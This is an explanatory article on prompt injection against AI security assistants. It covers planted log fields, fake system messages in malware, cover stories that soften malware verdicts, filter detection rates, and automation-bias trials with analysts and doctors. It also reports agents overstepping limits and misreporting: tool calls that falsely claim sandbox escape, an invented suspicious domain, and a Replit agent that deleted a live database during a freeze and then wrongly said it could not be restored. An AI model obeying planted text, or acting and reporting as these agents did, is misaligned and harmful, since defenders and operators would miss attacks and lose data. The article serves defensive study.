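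A model that recognises an attack can still do harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command but issued the rest, which would have changed a live setting. Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 71.9% of its attack runs, a share that only Opus 4.6 exceeded, but it issued dangerous commands in nearly a fifth of all its attack runs.

When Shah told the agents to report their findings and make no repairs, the hijack rate fell to 30.0% for Llama and below 2% for every other model. A triage agent that is only allowed to read logs is therefore less exposed to this attack. Planted text could still cause it to write a false report, but *LogJack* did not measure this.

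The filters did badly on the 32 attacks:

| Filter on tool results | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 1 of 32 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's open-source classifier | 1 of 32, plus one false alarm on a control |
| AWS Bedrock's filter | Did not inspect tool results |

The AWS entry concerns the filter's placement, not how well it recognises attacks. Developers can add the inspection themselves using sample code from Datadog, a monitoring company, which sends text to the Bedrock filter from within an agent's tool function. *LogJack* does not show how many attacks the filter would then catch.

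According to Shah, the filters detected the same planted texts when the timestamps, service names and other parts of a log entry were removed. Shah's explanation is that classifiers learn to recognise blunt orders to the model, while a log makes a planted command look like routine repair advice. This agrees with Liu's finding that the form of the text matters more than whether the detector has seen the attack. However, Shah gives no detection rates for the texts on their own.

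The two studies tested few of the same filters. Liu left out closed commercial services such as Azure's and Google's, and Shah did not test Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender, the two best detectors in Liu's comparison. *LogJack* is good evidence that several widely available filters miss instructions in logs, but a detector trained on logs might do much better. Shah also wrote all the attacks by hand and identified dangerous commands with unvalidated text patterns.

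Lowering the threshold would give a security team more false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) found that technical instructions accounted for 30% of a detector's false alarms on harmless prompts, and discussions of security or computer platforms for another 26%. Security logs and incident reports are full of both. The detector also missed some attacks that looked like ordinary meeting confirmations.

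The problem also exists outside test environments. SC Media reports that researchers from Tenet used fake log entries to get Claude Code to run a malicious software package. The agent was running Sonnet 4.6, which resisted all 160 attempts in *LogJack*. One successful demonstration does not give a success rate, but it shows that resisting those attempts does not guarantee resistance to differently worded text. The researchers also found more than 2,700 access keys exposed on websites, and outsiders could use these keys to write fake log entries.

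### What approving a command leaves open

Checking the agent's commands can catch some attacks that a filter on results misses. In *LogJack*, the filters also scanned the commands the agents issued. Shah reports that this partly succeeded, because dangerous commands contain recognisable patterns, but gives no rates for the individual filters. Shah recommends rules that allow read-only commands, require a person's approval for commands that change something, and block the most dangerous kinds.

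Those rules would rightly give the administrator's agent automatic approval to print the login records, since the command is harmless. But the approval covers only what the agent may run. It comes before the result exists, so it doesn't establish whether the log is complete, whether an intruder has edited it or whether the model will summarise it correctly.

Hirschberg (2026) argues in *Prompt Injection Through Tool Output Is Two Events (Your Screens Read One)* that each check covers only one moment of the agent loop. The filter on results examines a piece of text, the check on commands examines an authorised operation, and neither detects that the text caused the command. He suggests comparing each new command with the agent's past behaviour, so that a file sent to an unfamiliar address would stand out. Hirschberg is a co-founder of ARMO, which sells security monitoring, and he does not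 test his argument in the article.

His proposal is suited to attacks that make an agent do something unusual. In the login example, the agent runs its daily search, receives the false result and writes its report, so its history contains no unusual command that would reveal the attack.

### Which checks can see which failures

The table applies five checks to the four cases of the login example. The two filters look for hostile instructions. The last check compares the report with the harness's record, and that record with the log now on the server.

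| What went wrong | Filter on prompts | Filter on results | Check of the command | Check of the final text alone | Comparison with the record and the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated result: the command never ran | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Faulty result: only 50 lines came back | No | No | Only if the command set the limit | No | Yes |
| Tampered result: an attacker deleted three lines on the server | No | No | No | No | No, unless a copy exists elsewhere |
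| Misreported true result: the summary left the logins out | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The comparison works only if neither the model nor the attacker can alter the record. It would also reveal tampering between the server and the harness, since such tampering would leave the server's log intact.

The rows don't include hidden instructions because none of the four cases contains one. If the intruder had left the three logins in place and planted an instruction to ignore them, a filter on results might have found it. Liu's figures suggest that detection depends heavily on the attacker's aim. Every attack in the AgentDojo test tried to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes attacks that change how the agent answers the user's own question, which is closer to a false all-clear. A general language model that Liu used as a judge caught 69% and 61% of two kinds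 of code attack in BIPIA but only 1% of the attacks on the answer. Liu had asked the model about actions, which may explain part of the gap. The detector Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks on the answer.

### Why reading only the output fails too

Filtering the agent's final message instead of its inputs does not solve the problem, because a filter that checks only the text cannot tell whether a claim such as "No suspicious logins" is true. It can still catch a leaked password or an offensive reply, because those faults are visible in the text.

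An agent's output also includes its tool calls, and these can look correct while the accompanying text makes a false claim. *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 16 models and six simulated tools. Each tool's description listed a few permitted parameters, the settings a call may specify. Five tools would also have accepted risky parameters that their descriptions left out, such as one that switches off the sandbox, an isolated area meant to limit what a program can reach. The sixth, a weather tool, had no such parameters and served as a control.

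The user's request asked for something the listed parameters could not do, such as running code outside the sandbox. Alam and colleagues worded each request in four ways and used two sets of standing instructions, which gave 768 cases. They measured how often the model added a risky unlisted parameter to its call, and how often its text claimed or implied privileged behaviour. They call the second measure "unsafe intent".

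The models used a risky unlisted parameter in 0.78% of cases, but their text showed unsafe intent in 65.95%. For the tool that runs code, the rates were 0% and 100%. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B made a valid call to list some files and told the user that the code would run outside the sandbox. The call did not switch the sandbox off, so a real server would have run the code inside it. A parameter check would pass the call, and the user would wrongly believe that the code had run outside the sandbox.

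The measure of unsafe intent also counts a model that merely repeats a user's request as though it could fulfil it, so "intent" is a strong word. The 65.95% rate is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the requests deliberately asked for privileged actions. In half of the runs, Alam and colleagues also told the model to try its best even if the tool lacked the required ability. In the other half, they told it to use only listed parameters and to say when it could not complete the task, yet the rate of unsafe intent was slightly higher (67.3%, compared with 64.6%). They ran each case once and relied on a keyword search followed by a second model's judgement. No tool ran, so they measured what the models claimed and requested rather than what a server did.

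The keyword search could flag the claim about the sandbox because it contained suspicious words, but a false report that a search found nothing contains no such words. General-purpose judge models also struggled to detect faulty tool calls in Mozilla.ai's test. Even a judge model that interpreted the sandbox claim perfectly would need information from the server to determine where the code had run.

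## How can attackers make an AI security assistant report that all is well?

An intruder who wants the administrator's AI agent to report "no suspicious logins" can add text to the log instead of deleting entries. Servers record much of what outsiders send them word for word, so the log that the agent reads as evidence includes text written by the people under investigation.

In security work, the defender's own software collects the attacker's text, whereas an attacker who puts hostile text in a web page or email has to hope that an agent will fetch it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the log fields that an attacker can fill in, including the requested web address, the label a browser sends to identify itself and the user name in a login attempt. One request can carry both an attack and a message to the model that will later assess it. The message can still reach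 an agent if the request is blocked, because the block may create a log entry that the agent reads. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) summarises laboratory demonstrations of this.

Forged log entries are older than language models. OWASP's *Log Injection*, a reference page last revised in 2019, warns that attackers can forge entries if a program writes users' input to its log without checking it. A forged entry could already mislead a person or confuse a program that reads logs, but a language model may also follow it as an instruction.

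### One user name, from the server to the analyst

Suppose an intruder has stolen a password and logs in to the server three times from an outside address. The log entries for these logins contain the name of a real account, so the intruder can't put a message in them. But a failed login can contain any name, so the intruder tries once more and enters a sentence addressed to an AI assistant as the username. The server rejects the login and records the time, the source address and the username.

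The SOC's software copies the entry to a central store, the SIEM (security information and event management system), which splits it into fields. The intruder's sentence is now in the user-name field, next to a time that the server supplied. When an analyst asks the assistant to summarize the day's logins, that sentence enters the prompt along with the analyst's question.

If the model follows the planted sentence, it leaves the three logins out of its summary or explains them away. The analyst then sees a short paragraph in the assistant's usual style. The planted sentence is still in the store, but the analyst would have to open the original entries to find it.

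LevelBlue, a security company, demonstrated most of this path with Windows records of failed logins. Its *Scenario 3* describes how a consultant entered 120 characters as a user name and another 120 as a domain. The records kept all of them, although he had read that Windows limits user names to 20 characters. He then asked a language model, which he does not name, to summarize a failed login with planted text in both fields. The model replaced the real workstation and source address with false ones from the text and did not mention the change.

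This decoy would have led an analyst to investigate an uninvolved payroll computer while the attack continued elsewhere. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, an earlier post on the same research, reports that planted text can also hide an attack altogether.

The Microsoft product in this demonstration was Windows event logging, not one of Microsoft's AI assistants. Microsoft's security response centre decided that the long fields did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. That decision is defensible because investigators may want the full text of a strange login attempt, and the text causes harm only when a model treats it as an instruction. LevelBlue published one model response for this scenario, so the demonstration does not provide a success rate.

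### Wrong verdicts, missing facts and abandoned analyses

Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, an abstract for the DEF CON 34 security conference, distinguishes between steering what an agent concludes and preventing it from concluding anything. An attacker can steer the conclusion either by changing the verdict or by keeping a fact out of the report. That makes three outcomes, which look quite different to the analyst:

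| Outcome | What the assistant returns | In the login example |
|---|---|---|
| False "benign" | A wrong verdict | The alert about the outside login, labelled harmless |
| Omitted fact | A summary without the attack | A paragraph about routine staff logins |
| Aborted analysis | An error, a refusal or a partial answer | A message that the log could not be read |

A false "benign" verdict can close an alert without further review if the SOC has automated closure. An omitted fact may be harder to catch, because every sentence in the summary can still be true. An aborted analysis is the easiest of the three to notice, if somebody checks the failures.

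### Labels, summaries and advice

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text produces a false "benign" label or a misleading summary. They had GPT-4o-mini label log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. For each of these three tasks, they generated 200 entries, of which 120 recorded attacks, such as password guessing, and 80 were harmless. They added text to one field of each attack entry and had the model process all 200.

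They tried four classes of planted text:

- A direct override bluntly orders the model to disregard its instructions.
- A persona hijack claims to come from someone with authority, such as a member of the security team.
- Context manipulation imitates the structure around the log, so that the log seems to have ended and a trusted source seems to have given a verdict.
- An obfuscated payload makes an instruction look like encoded data.

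An attack on the label succeeded if the model called the entry benign. An attack on the summary succeeded if the model left the attack out of the summary, accepted the planted instruction or ended with a benign judgement. An attack on the advice succeeded if the model recommended no action or discouraged escalation.

Each cell below gives the success rate without a defence, then with the defence that did best on average. That defence marked every field as untrusted data and restricted the output to a few fixed forms.

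| Planted text | False "benign" label | Misleading summary | Advice not to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| Persona hijack | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Context manipulation | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Obfuscated payload | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Blunt overrides never changed a label, with or without a defence. They spoiled some summaries, most often (15%) when a keyword filter had first removed suspicious phrases from the log. The filter may have deleted the words that would have warned the model.

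Pandey and Bhujang attribute the weakness of summaries to the number of decisions the model makes in writing one. It must choose which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express uncertainty, and planted text can influence each choice. Labeling an entry takes only one decision, and the signs of an attack in the entry count against the label "benign".

By their count, none of the summaries behind the 96% gave an explicit "benign" label. The model omitted the attack, softened it or concluded that nothing needed to be done. They warn that a monitor looking only for explicit labels would miss nearly all of these summaries. However, the sample summary they print describes its log entry as "classified as benign", so their count evidently missed some explicit verdicts. The 96% includes both false verdicts and omitted facts, but the proportion of each is uncertain.

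Averaged over all tasks and all four classes, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without a defence. The rate was 17.3% when the prompt marked each field as untrusted, 13.2% when a keyword filter also removed suspicious phrases, and 11.8% when the output was restricted instead.

Marking the fields cut false "benign" labels after a persona hijack from 68% to 15%, but adding the output restriction raised them to 33%, an increase hidden in the averages. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having to choose between two labels makes the model more likely to answer "benign". This explanation does not fit well with their description of the method, in which "suspicious" was a third option.

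GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the log entries were synthetic, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current assistant would perform in a working SOC. The study also had no run in which the model processed the same attacks without planted text. The rows of zeros suggest that the model would rarely have mistaken the attacks for harmless traffic without that text, although an obvious override might have made an entry look more suspicious.

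Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator of an AI analyst, based on earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would change 92% of labels without a defence, but the real model changed none. Rates from older studies can therefore be badly wrong for newer models, and the figures in the table may also be wrong for later ones.

### Why the reported rates differ

In July 2026, two months after that study, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher headline figure in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, an attack success rate of up to 88.2%. Their test set, LogInject-1.0, has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 (20%) are adversarial. They tested three production models and four attack goals: concealing activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the assistant's output.

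The highest rate under baseline conditions was 88.2%, and the average across the three models was 83.4%. Of the four goals, only concealment aims to make the assistant report falsely that all is well. The rates also include attacks that make it raise a false alarm or leak information, so 88.2% is not the chance that an attacked company receives a clean report.

The two studies' results are closer than they look, because 26.6% is an average over strong and weak attacks, while 88.2% is a maximum. Pandey and Bhujang's highest rate was 96%. Their average without a defence includes direct overrides and obfuscated payloads, which did little or nothing. The average for persona hijacks and context manipulation alone is about 50%. The remaining difference may come from the models, the wording of the attacks or their goals, since making an assistant print something extra could be easier than making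 it overlook an attack.

Two studies found similar success rates for attacks when defences were in place. Karanjai and colleagues combined input filters, stricter prompts and output checks, and 8.4% of attacks still worked. Pandey and Bhujang report an average of 11.8% under one defence. Attackers would favour methods that work better than average, though, and context manipulation still produced misleading summaries in 38% of cases under that defence.

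Karanjai and colleagues also split the planted text across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would process only fragments. These attacks succeeded in 76.4% of cases. Shah had already found that commercial filters missed planted commands inside realistic logs, and splitting the text makes it even harder for such filters to detect.

The number of entries the model reads at once also matters. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested five small open models in 2,250 runs, with text planted in the browser identifier. A search step picked the entries that seemed relevant to the analyst's question, and the model summarised them. The planted text was meant to make the summary give an attacker's email address as the contact for the incident, so this test did not measure false all-clears either.

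The attack worked in 16.1% of all runs, but the rate varied widely. It succeeded 60.4% of the time with one planted entry in a log of ten, but never with one in 50, even though the planted entry reached the model in every one of those runs. With one in 100, the search step never selected the planted entry, so the 0% success rate there doesn't measure the models' resistance.

A busy log can therefore protect an assistant by accident. Analysts often remove that protection by asking a good question, which narrows thousands of entries to a handful. A search for outside logins in the administrator's log would return three lines, perhaps along with the intruder's failed attempt. Pandey and Bhujang had their model process each entry separately, so no other traffic diluted the planted text, which may have raised the rates they reported.

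### How the analyst's request changes the result

An investigator can also lower the risk, at least for some models, by asking for the result in a stricter form. Nakajima's Black Hat Asia 2026 talk, *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, described tests of agents that investigate computers after a break-in. The agents used an MCP server to access Velociraptor, a program that collects evidence from many machines.

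In the main scenario, the attacker already controlled a Windows computer and planted text in the settings of a scheduled task, a program that Windows starts at set times. Malicious software often uses such tasks to survive a restart, so an investigator would look there. The attacker structured the text like a tool result and claimed an administrator's authority, combining the two methods that worked best against GPT-4o-mini. In the text, the attacker instructed the agent to report that it had found no threat.

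Nakajima ran each of four models 50 times with each of four requests, which ranged from a detailed request with a fixed output format to a casual one. These are the shares of runs in which the attack succeeded:

| Request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
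| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual request | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

Nakajima describes the effect of the fixed format as a reduction to about 0% across all models, which overstates the effect on gpt-oss-120B. The drop is still large, especially for Qwen3-235B, and it seems to conflict with GPT-4o-mini's 33% rate of false "benign" labels when its output was restricted.

GPT-4o-mini, however, had to produce only a label, while Nakajima's format also required a confidence score, reasons, signs of compromise and a list of notable tasks, so the model had to go back to the evidence to fill it in. The detailed request also told the agent to look for odd file paths and elevated privileges, while the casual one asked for a quick impression in a sentence, so some of the benefit may come from those directions instead of the format. A fixed format could also stop the agent from printing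 the dictated sentence but still let it mark the computer as not suspicious. Nakajima's slides do not define success precisely enough to rule this out.

Planted text also made agents report a legitimate Windows task as malicious, and in other scenarios it led them to run commands for the attacker. Limiting the agents' permissions to those of an investigator blocked the commands but not the false reports, because an agent needs no special permission to write that it found nothing.

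### Cover stories in malicious files

SOCs also use language models to assess suspicious files, and in these cases the attacker has written the entire file. Ordinary software first extracts some of the file's contents, such as readable text and the names of the operating-system functions it uses. The model then uses this extract to judge whether the file is malware, usually without anyone running the file.

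In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether a false cover story could change that judgement. They left the suspicious features of malicious files visible but added material that presented the files as part of a legitimate security product. The story contained no instructions to the model, so a filter that looks for hostile instructions would find none.

The researchers began with 50 malicious Windows files and kept the 35 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had identified as malicious. They also altered 40 malicious Linux files. Each model could answer "benign", "unknown", "suspicious" or "malicious".

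| Model | Windows files called benign | Windows files not called malicious | Linux files called benign | Linux files not called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The two newer models never produced a false "benign", but they gave softer verdicts, which would delay those cases in a SOC that handles "malicious" files first. Even when the verdict stayed "malicious", average stated confidence fell by 0.074 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.019 for Claude Opus 4.7, on a scale from 0 to 1.

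The count of softer verdicts overstates the attack's effect on GPT-5.5 Pro, because Choi and colleagues selected the files based on Gemini's original verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro had rated at least nine of its 25 files as only suspicious before anyone altered them, so the cover story could have downgraded at most 16. For Claude Opus 4.7, the maximum is 14.

The attack worked better when the story fitted the file. On Gemini, a general claim that the file was harmless changed 40.0% of the Windows verdicts to "benign", while a story that explained the suspicious functions changed 82.9%. Many of those functions also occur in real security products, which monitor other programs in similar ways. The Linux files looked more like malware for internet-connected devices than like the claimed product, and all three models were harder to mislead about them.

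A blunt override in the same files changed none of Gemini's 35 verdicts, although the model accepted a plausible explanation in 30 cases. Testing an assistant only with blunt overrides would give a very misleading picture of its safety.

Choi and colleagues also told Gemini to treat text in the file as the attacker's and to verify any claims in that text. In a repeat of the test, this reduced false "benign" verdicts from 29 of 35 to 15. The instruction gave the model little means of verifying claims. They recommend that ordinary software first check the claims, for example by testing whether the named company signed the file, and then tell the model which ones it has confirmed.

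The researchers did not run the altered files, but they infer that the malware would still work because they left its executable parts unchanged. Windows Defender, a conventional virus scanner, also missed 10 of the 39 Windows files it had detected before the changes. Defender does not interpret the story, so the added material presumably interfered with the features it matches.

### Malware that tries to stop the analysis

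Malware authors have tried to mislead AI analysts outside the laboratory too. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described a Windows program, which its author apparently named Skynet, containing an instruction to report that the file held no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither obeyed. The program looked like an unfinished experiment, since it set up resources it never used and printed stolen data to the screen.

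The instruction in Skynet was meant to produce a false "benign" verdict. Some later malware is designed to prevent any verdict. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) mentions two examples. Leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware contains a string intended to stop Claude Code from analysing it, and a program in the Hades campaign opens with a fake header intended to disrupt AI analysis. Each relied on a single block of text.

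The macOS.Gaslight malware, which SentinelLABS reported in June 2026, carries 38 invented system messages. It gives its operator remote control of the Mac and contains a script that collects browser data, command histories and a copy of the user's password store. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

The fake messages report expired credentials, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures, and some warn of security problems in the analysis itself. They are formatted the way a harness might separate its own instructions from the file being analyzed. If this worked, the model would mistake text from the malware for messages about its own session. According to SentinelLABS, the aim is to make an AI triage tool abort, cut short or refuse the analysis.

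SentinelLABS relied on static analysis, studying the file without running it, and reports no test of the messages against any AI tool. The case therefore shows what the malware's author was attempting, but not that any tool was fooled. The report also notes that no conventional scanner on VirusTotal detected the file at the time, but this is not evidence that the messages work, because they target language models rather than those scanners.

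The method is plausible, however, because it exploits behaviour that developers want. In tests by Sethi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash honestly reported a failure every time a tool returned an explicit error. An agent that stops when its memory seems exhausted is acting sensibly on the information it has. The harness could expose the deception, since its own record would contain no such failure.

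An aborted analysis becomes a false all-clear only if the triage software treats it as one. Software that raises an alert only when the model returns "malicious" will handle an aborted analysis the same way as a "benign" verdict. If it instead sends every unfinished file to a person, the malware gains some time but also draws attention to itself. Similarly, Choi and colleagues ranked "unknown" just above "benign" because it prompts no immediate action from an analyst.

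## Why do people accept a false all-clear?

An analyst who reads "no suspicious logins" can often open the original log and check. Whether they do depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice and give too little weight to evidence against it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning.

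*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that people who rely on a machine make two kinds of error. They follow wrong advice, or they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A false all-clear can cause either error. An analyst might close an alert because it was wrongly labelled "benign", or never look for three outside logins because a summary left them out.

Checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. To check the login report, an analyst has to open another program, write a search and read the results, while closing the alert may take one click.

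### A trial with security analysts

The most direct evidence comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works at Microsoft and tested the company's own agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files). In the study, 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft each judged whether 25 real emails were malicious, and they earned more if they were fast and accurate.

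Fifty-two analysts worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open its explanation. The remaining 59 received the emails in the order the agent had chosen but saw no verdicts.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create its mistakes. To make a false all-clear, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a generic explanation that suited the email. A message that impersonated Microsoft 365, for example, received the explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one false all-clear and one harmless email marked as malicious.

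The table shows how often analysts judged each kind of email wrongly.

| Email and the agent's verdict | Wrong, with the agent's verdict | Wrong, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, called malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, called harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, called malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, called harmless | 46% | 17% |

The false all-clear raised the share of analysts who missed a malicious email from 17% to 46%. A false alarm made only a six-point difference, which could easily be due to chance. Analysts with the agent also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than analysts without it. They seem to have investigated further when the agent labeled an email malicious and moved on when it labeled one not malicious.

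They had reason to trust the "not malicious" verdicts. Bono had told them that such verdicts were right 95% of the time, and this was true of the verdicts in their queues.

The order of the emails may explain part of the effect. The agent put the emails it called malicious first, so analysts who used it reached the emails it had wrongly cleared during a long run of harmless ones. Analysts without AI saw the emails in random order. Another group had the agent's order but not its verdicts. That group's miss rate on the wrongly cleared emails could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono does not report it.

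This is good evidence that professional analysts accept false all-clears, but it is one trial of one task. The analysts had everything they needed in a folder for each email, so the trial did not test how well people decide what else to look for, which someone checking a summary of a server log has to do.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) compared ways of explaining an AI system's advice. Twelve analysts and 12 students each judged 16 simulated alerts. They were right 71% of the time when the advice came with a short written explanation, and 82% when they saw a confidence bar and could open an explanation beneath it. People read the written explanations quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. But everyone in the study had AI advice, and Rajhans does not report how often people followed wrong advice, so the study cannot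 measure automation bias.

### Trials with doctors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

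The physicians who received flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These figures cover all six cases, so the drop on the three with errors was probably larger. However, the trial had no group without AI. The gap does not come from automation bias alone, because a physician who ignored a bad recommendation would still lack the help that the other group got from a correct one.

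*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later tested a remedy in a trial of 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a coloured rating of each recommendation, averaged from three other models' ratings. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The remedy might fail in the login example, because all three models could read the same edited log and rate the false report as sound.

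Professional experience helps, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions on 50 mammograms, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of the least experienced from 79.7% to 19.8%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' decisions, also found that more experienced people relied less on suggestions, and that people relied on them more under time pressure.

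Other evidence suggests that experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice. But Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar kind of task with money at stake, and the effect was still large.

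Evidence on programmers is less direct. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that earlier studies disagree about inspecting data by eye. One found that it worked as a check, while another found that it made people overconfident in wrong results.

### An assistant in a working SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts used an AI agent on live alerts. Two of the researchers joined a university's security operations center as analysts and built the agent, which gathered evidence and drafted a report on each alert. Six other analysts then used it on 108 tickets, the center's records of its alerts, between late April and July 2026.

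The analysts reused text from the draft in 98 of the 108 reports and filed 35 drafts word for word. They sent the agent a follow-up message on only 17 tickets. They were less willing to accept its verdict, which they changed on 36 tickets.

By the paper's counts, 34 of those 36 changes made the verdict less serious, including seven in which the agent called a case malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The counts also imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts. All 38 may have been right, but nobody rechecked the tickets independently.

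Analysts often had good reasons to lower a verdict. Fifteen of the 26 alerts they changed from "uncertain" to "benign" came from one detection rule, which flagged a networking service that students commonly run on their own devices. The agent did not know that this was normal at the university.

On one ticket, the agent named a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any tool result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst discovered that the agent had made it up only by asking where it came from. Banstola and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of vigilance, but the discovery depended on one person's question.

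For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security operations centre (SOC) practitioners at 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of language models. Over-reliance ranked highest in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could let an attack go unnoticed. One SOC manager described how people skip one review because the tool has worked well, then skip more until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they themselves did not always check the output. They blamed causes including time pressure, fatigue and feeling less responsible when an AI system shares the decision. These causes are the participants' opinions, and the interviews did not measure how often anyone missed an attack.

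### Why experience may not correct the error

An analyst could learn to distrust an assistant by discovering its mistakes. False alarms are easy to discover because the analyst investigates each one and finds nothing, but a wrongly closed alert leaves the queue, and the analyst may never look at it again.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 alerts, 10 are real attacks. The assistant escalates five of them, wrongly closes the other five, and correctly closes all 990 harmless alerts.

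| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Closed | 5 | 990 | 995 |

The assistant has missed half the attacks, yet it is right about 99.5% of all alerts. About 0.5% of the closed alerts are real (5 out of 995). Suppose that a careful analyst rechecks 50 closed alerts at random. The analyst finds nothing if all five missed attacks fall among the 945 alerts outside the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is

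1 − (945/995 × 944/994 × 943/993 × 942/992 × 941/991) ≈ 23%

In the other 77% of cases, the analyst sees 50 correct decisions out of 50 and has reason to trust the assistant more. If the analyst checks 50 alerts from each of four such batches of 1,000, the chance of finding no mistake in any of them is still about 36%. To have a 95% chance of finding a mistake in a single batch, the analyst would have to recheck about 450 alerts, which would use up much of the time the assistant saves.

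A run of good results can also undo what an analyst has learned from a mistake. *When AI Persuades* (2026) tested people's trust in AI advice with misleading explanations. It found that trust fell gradually as people repeatedly detected attacks and recovered over runs of honest advice.

The 23% figure holds only if the analyst recognises every missed attack in the sample. If analysts overlooked 46% of them, as they did with the false all-clears in Bono's trial, the chance of finding one would fall to about 13%.

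Assuming that the assistant misses half the attacks is pessimistic but plausible. All five agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues first compared missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, although an improved design missed only 3.1%. Sampling is even less informative with a better assistant. If the assistant missed only one of the ten attacks, a sample of 50 would have about a 5% chance of including that attack.

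Real analysts do get some other feedback. One break-in may set off several alerts, so catching one can lead them to the rest. They may also discover a missed attack when the damage appears, but by then the false all-clear has already done harm.

### Two operators whose agents misinformed them

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose software writes and runs programs from ordinary requests. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes.

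In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent told him it could not restore the database and had destroyed every earlier version. He later found that the rollback, a function that returns a project to an earlier state, did work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

This was a false report of disaster, the opposite of an all-clear, but it could have done similar harm by stopping Lemkin from trying to recover the data. He seemed to believe it at first, according to The Stack, even though Replit's documentation said that a rollback also reverses database changes. Trying the rollback settled the question, which more conversation with the agent could not have done.

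The agent had also made up output earlier in the project. Some accounts connect this with a cover-up of the deletion, but Gizmodo places it around the fourth day, before Lemkin discovered the loss. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the agent's later apology, which called the deletion "a catastrophic error in judgment". The same model had been wrong about the rollback, so the apology is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

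Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and said the company had backups. Replit then began to separate development databases from live ones.

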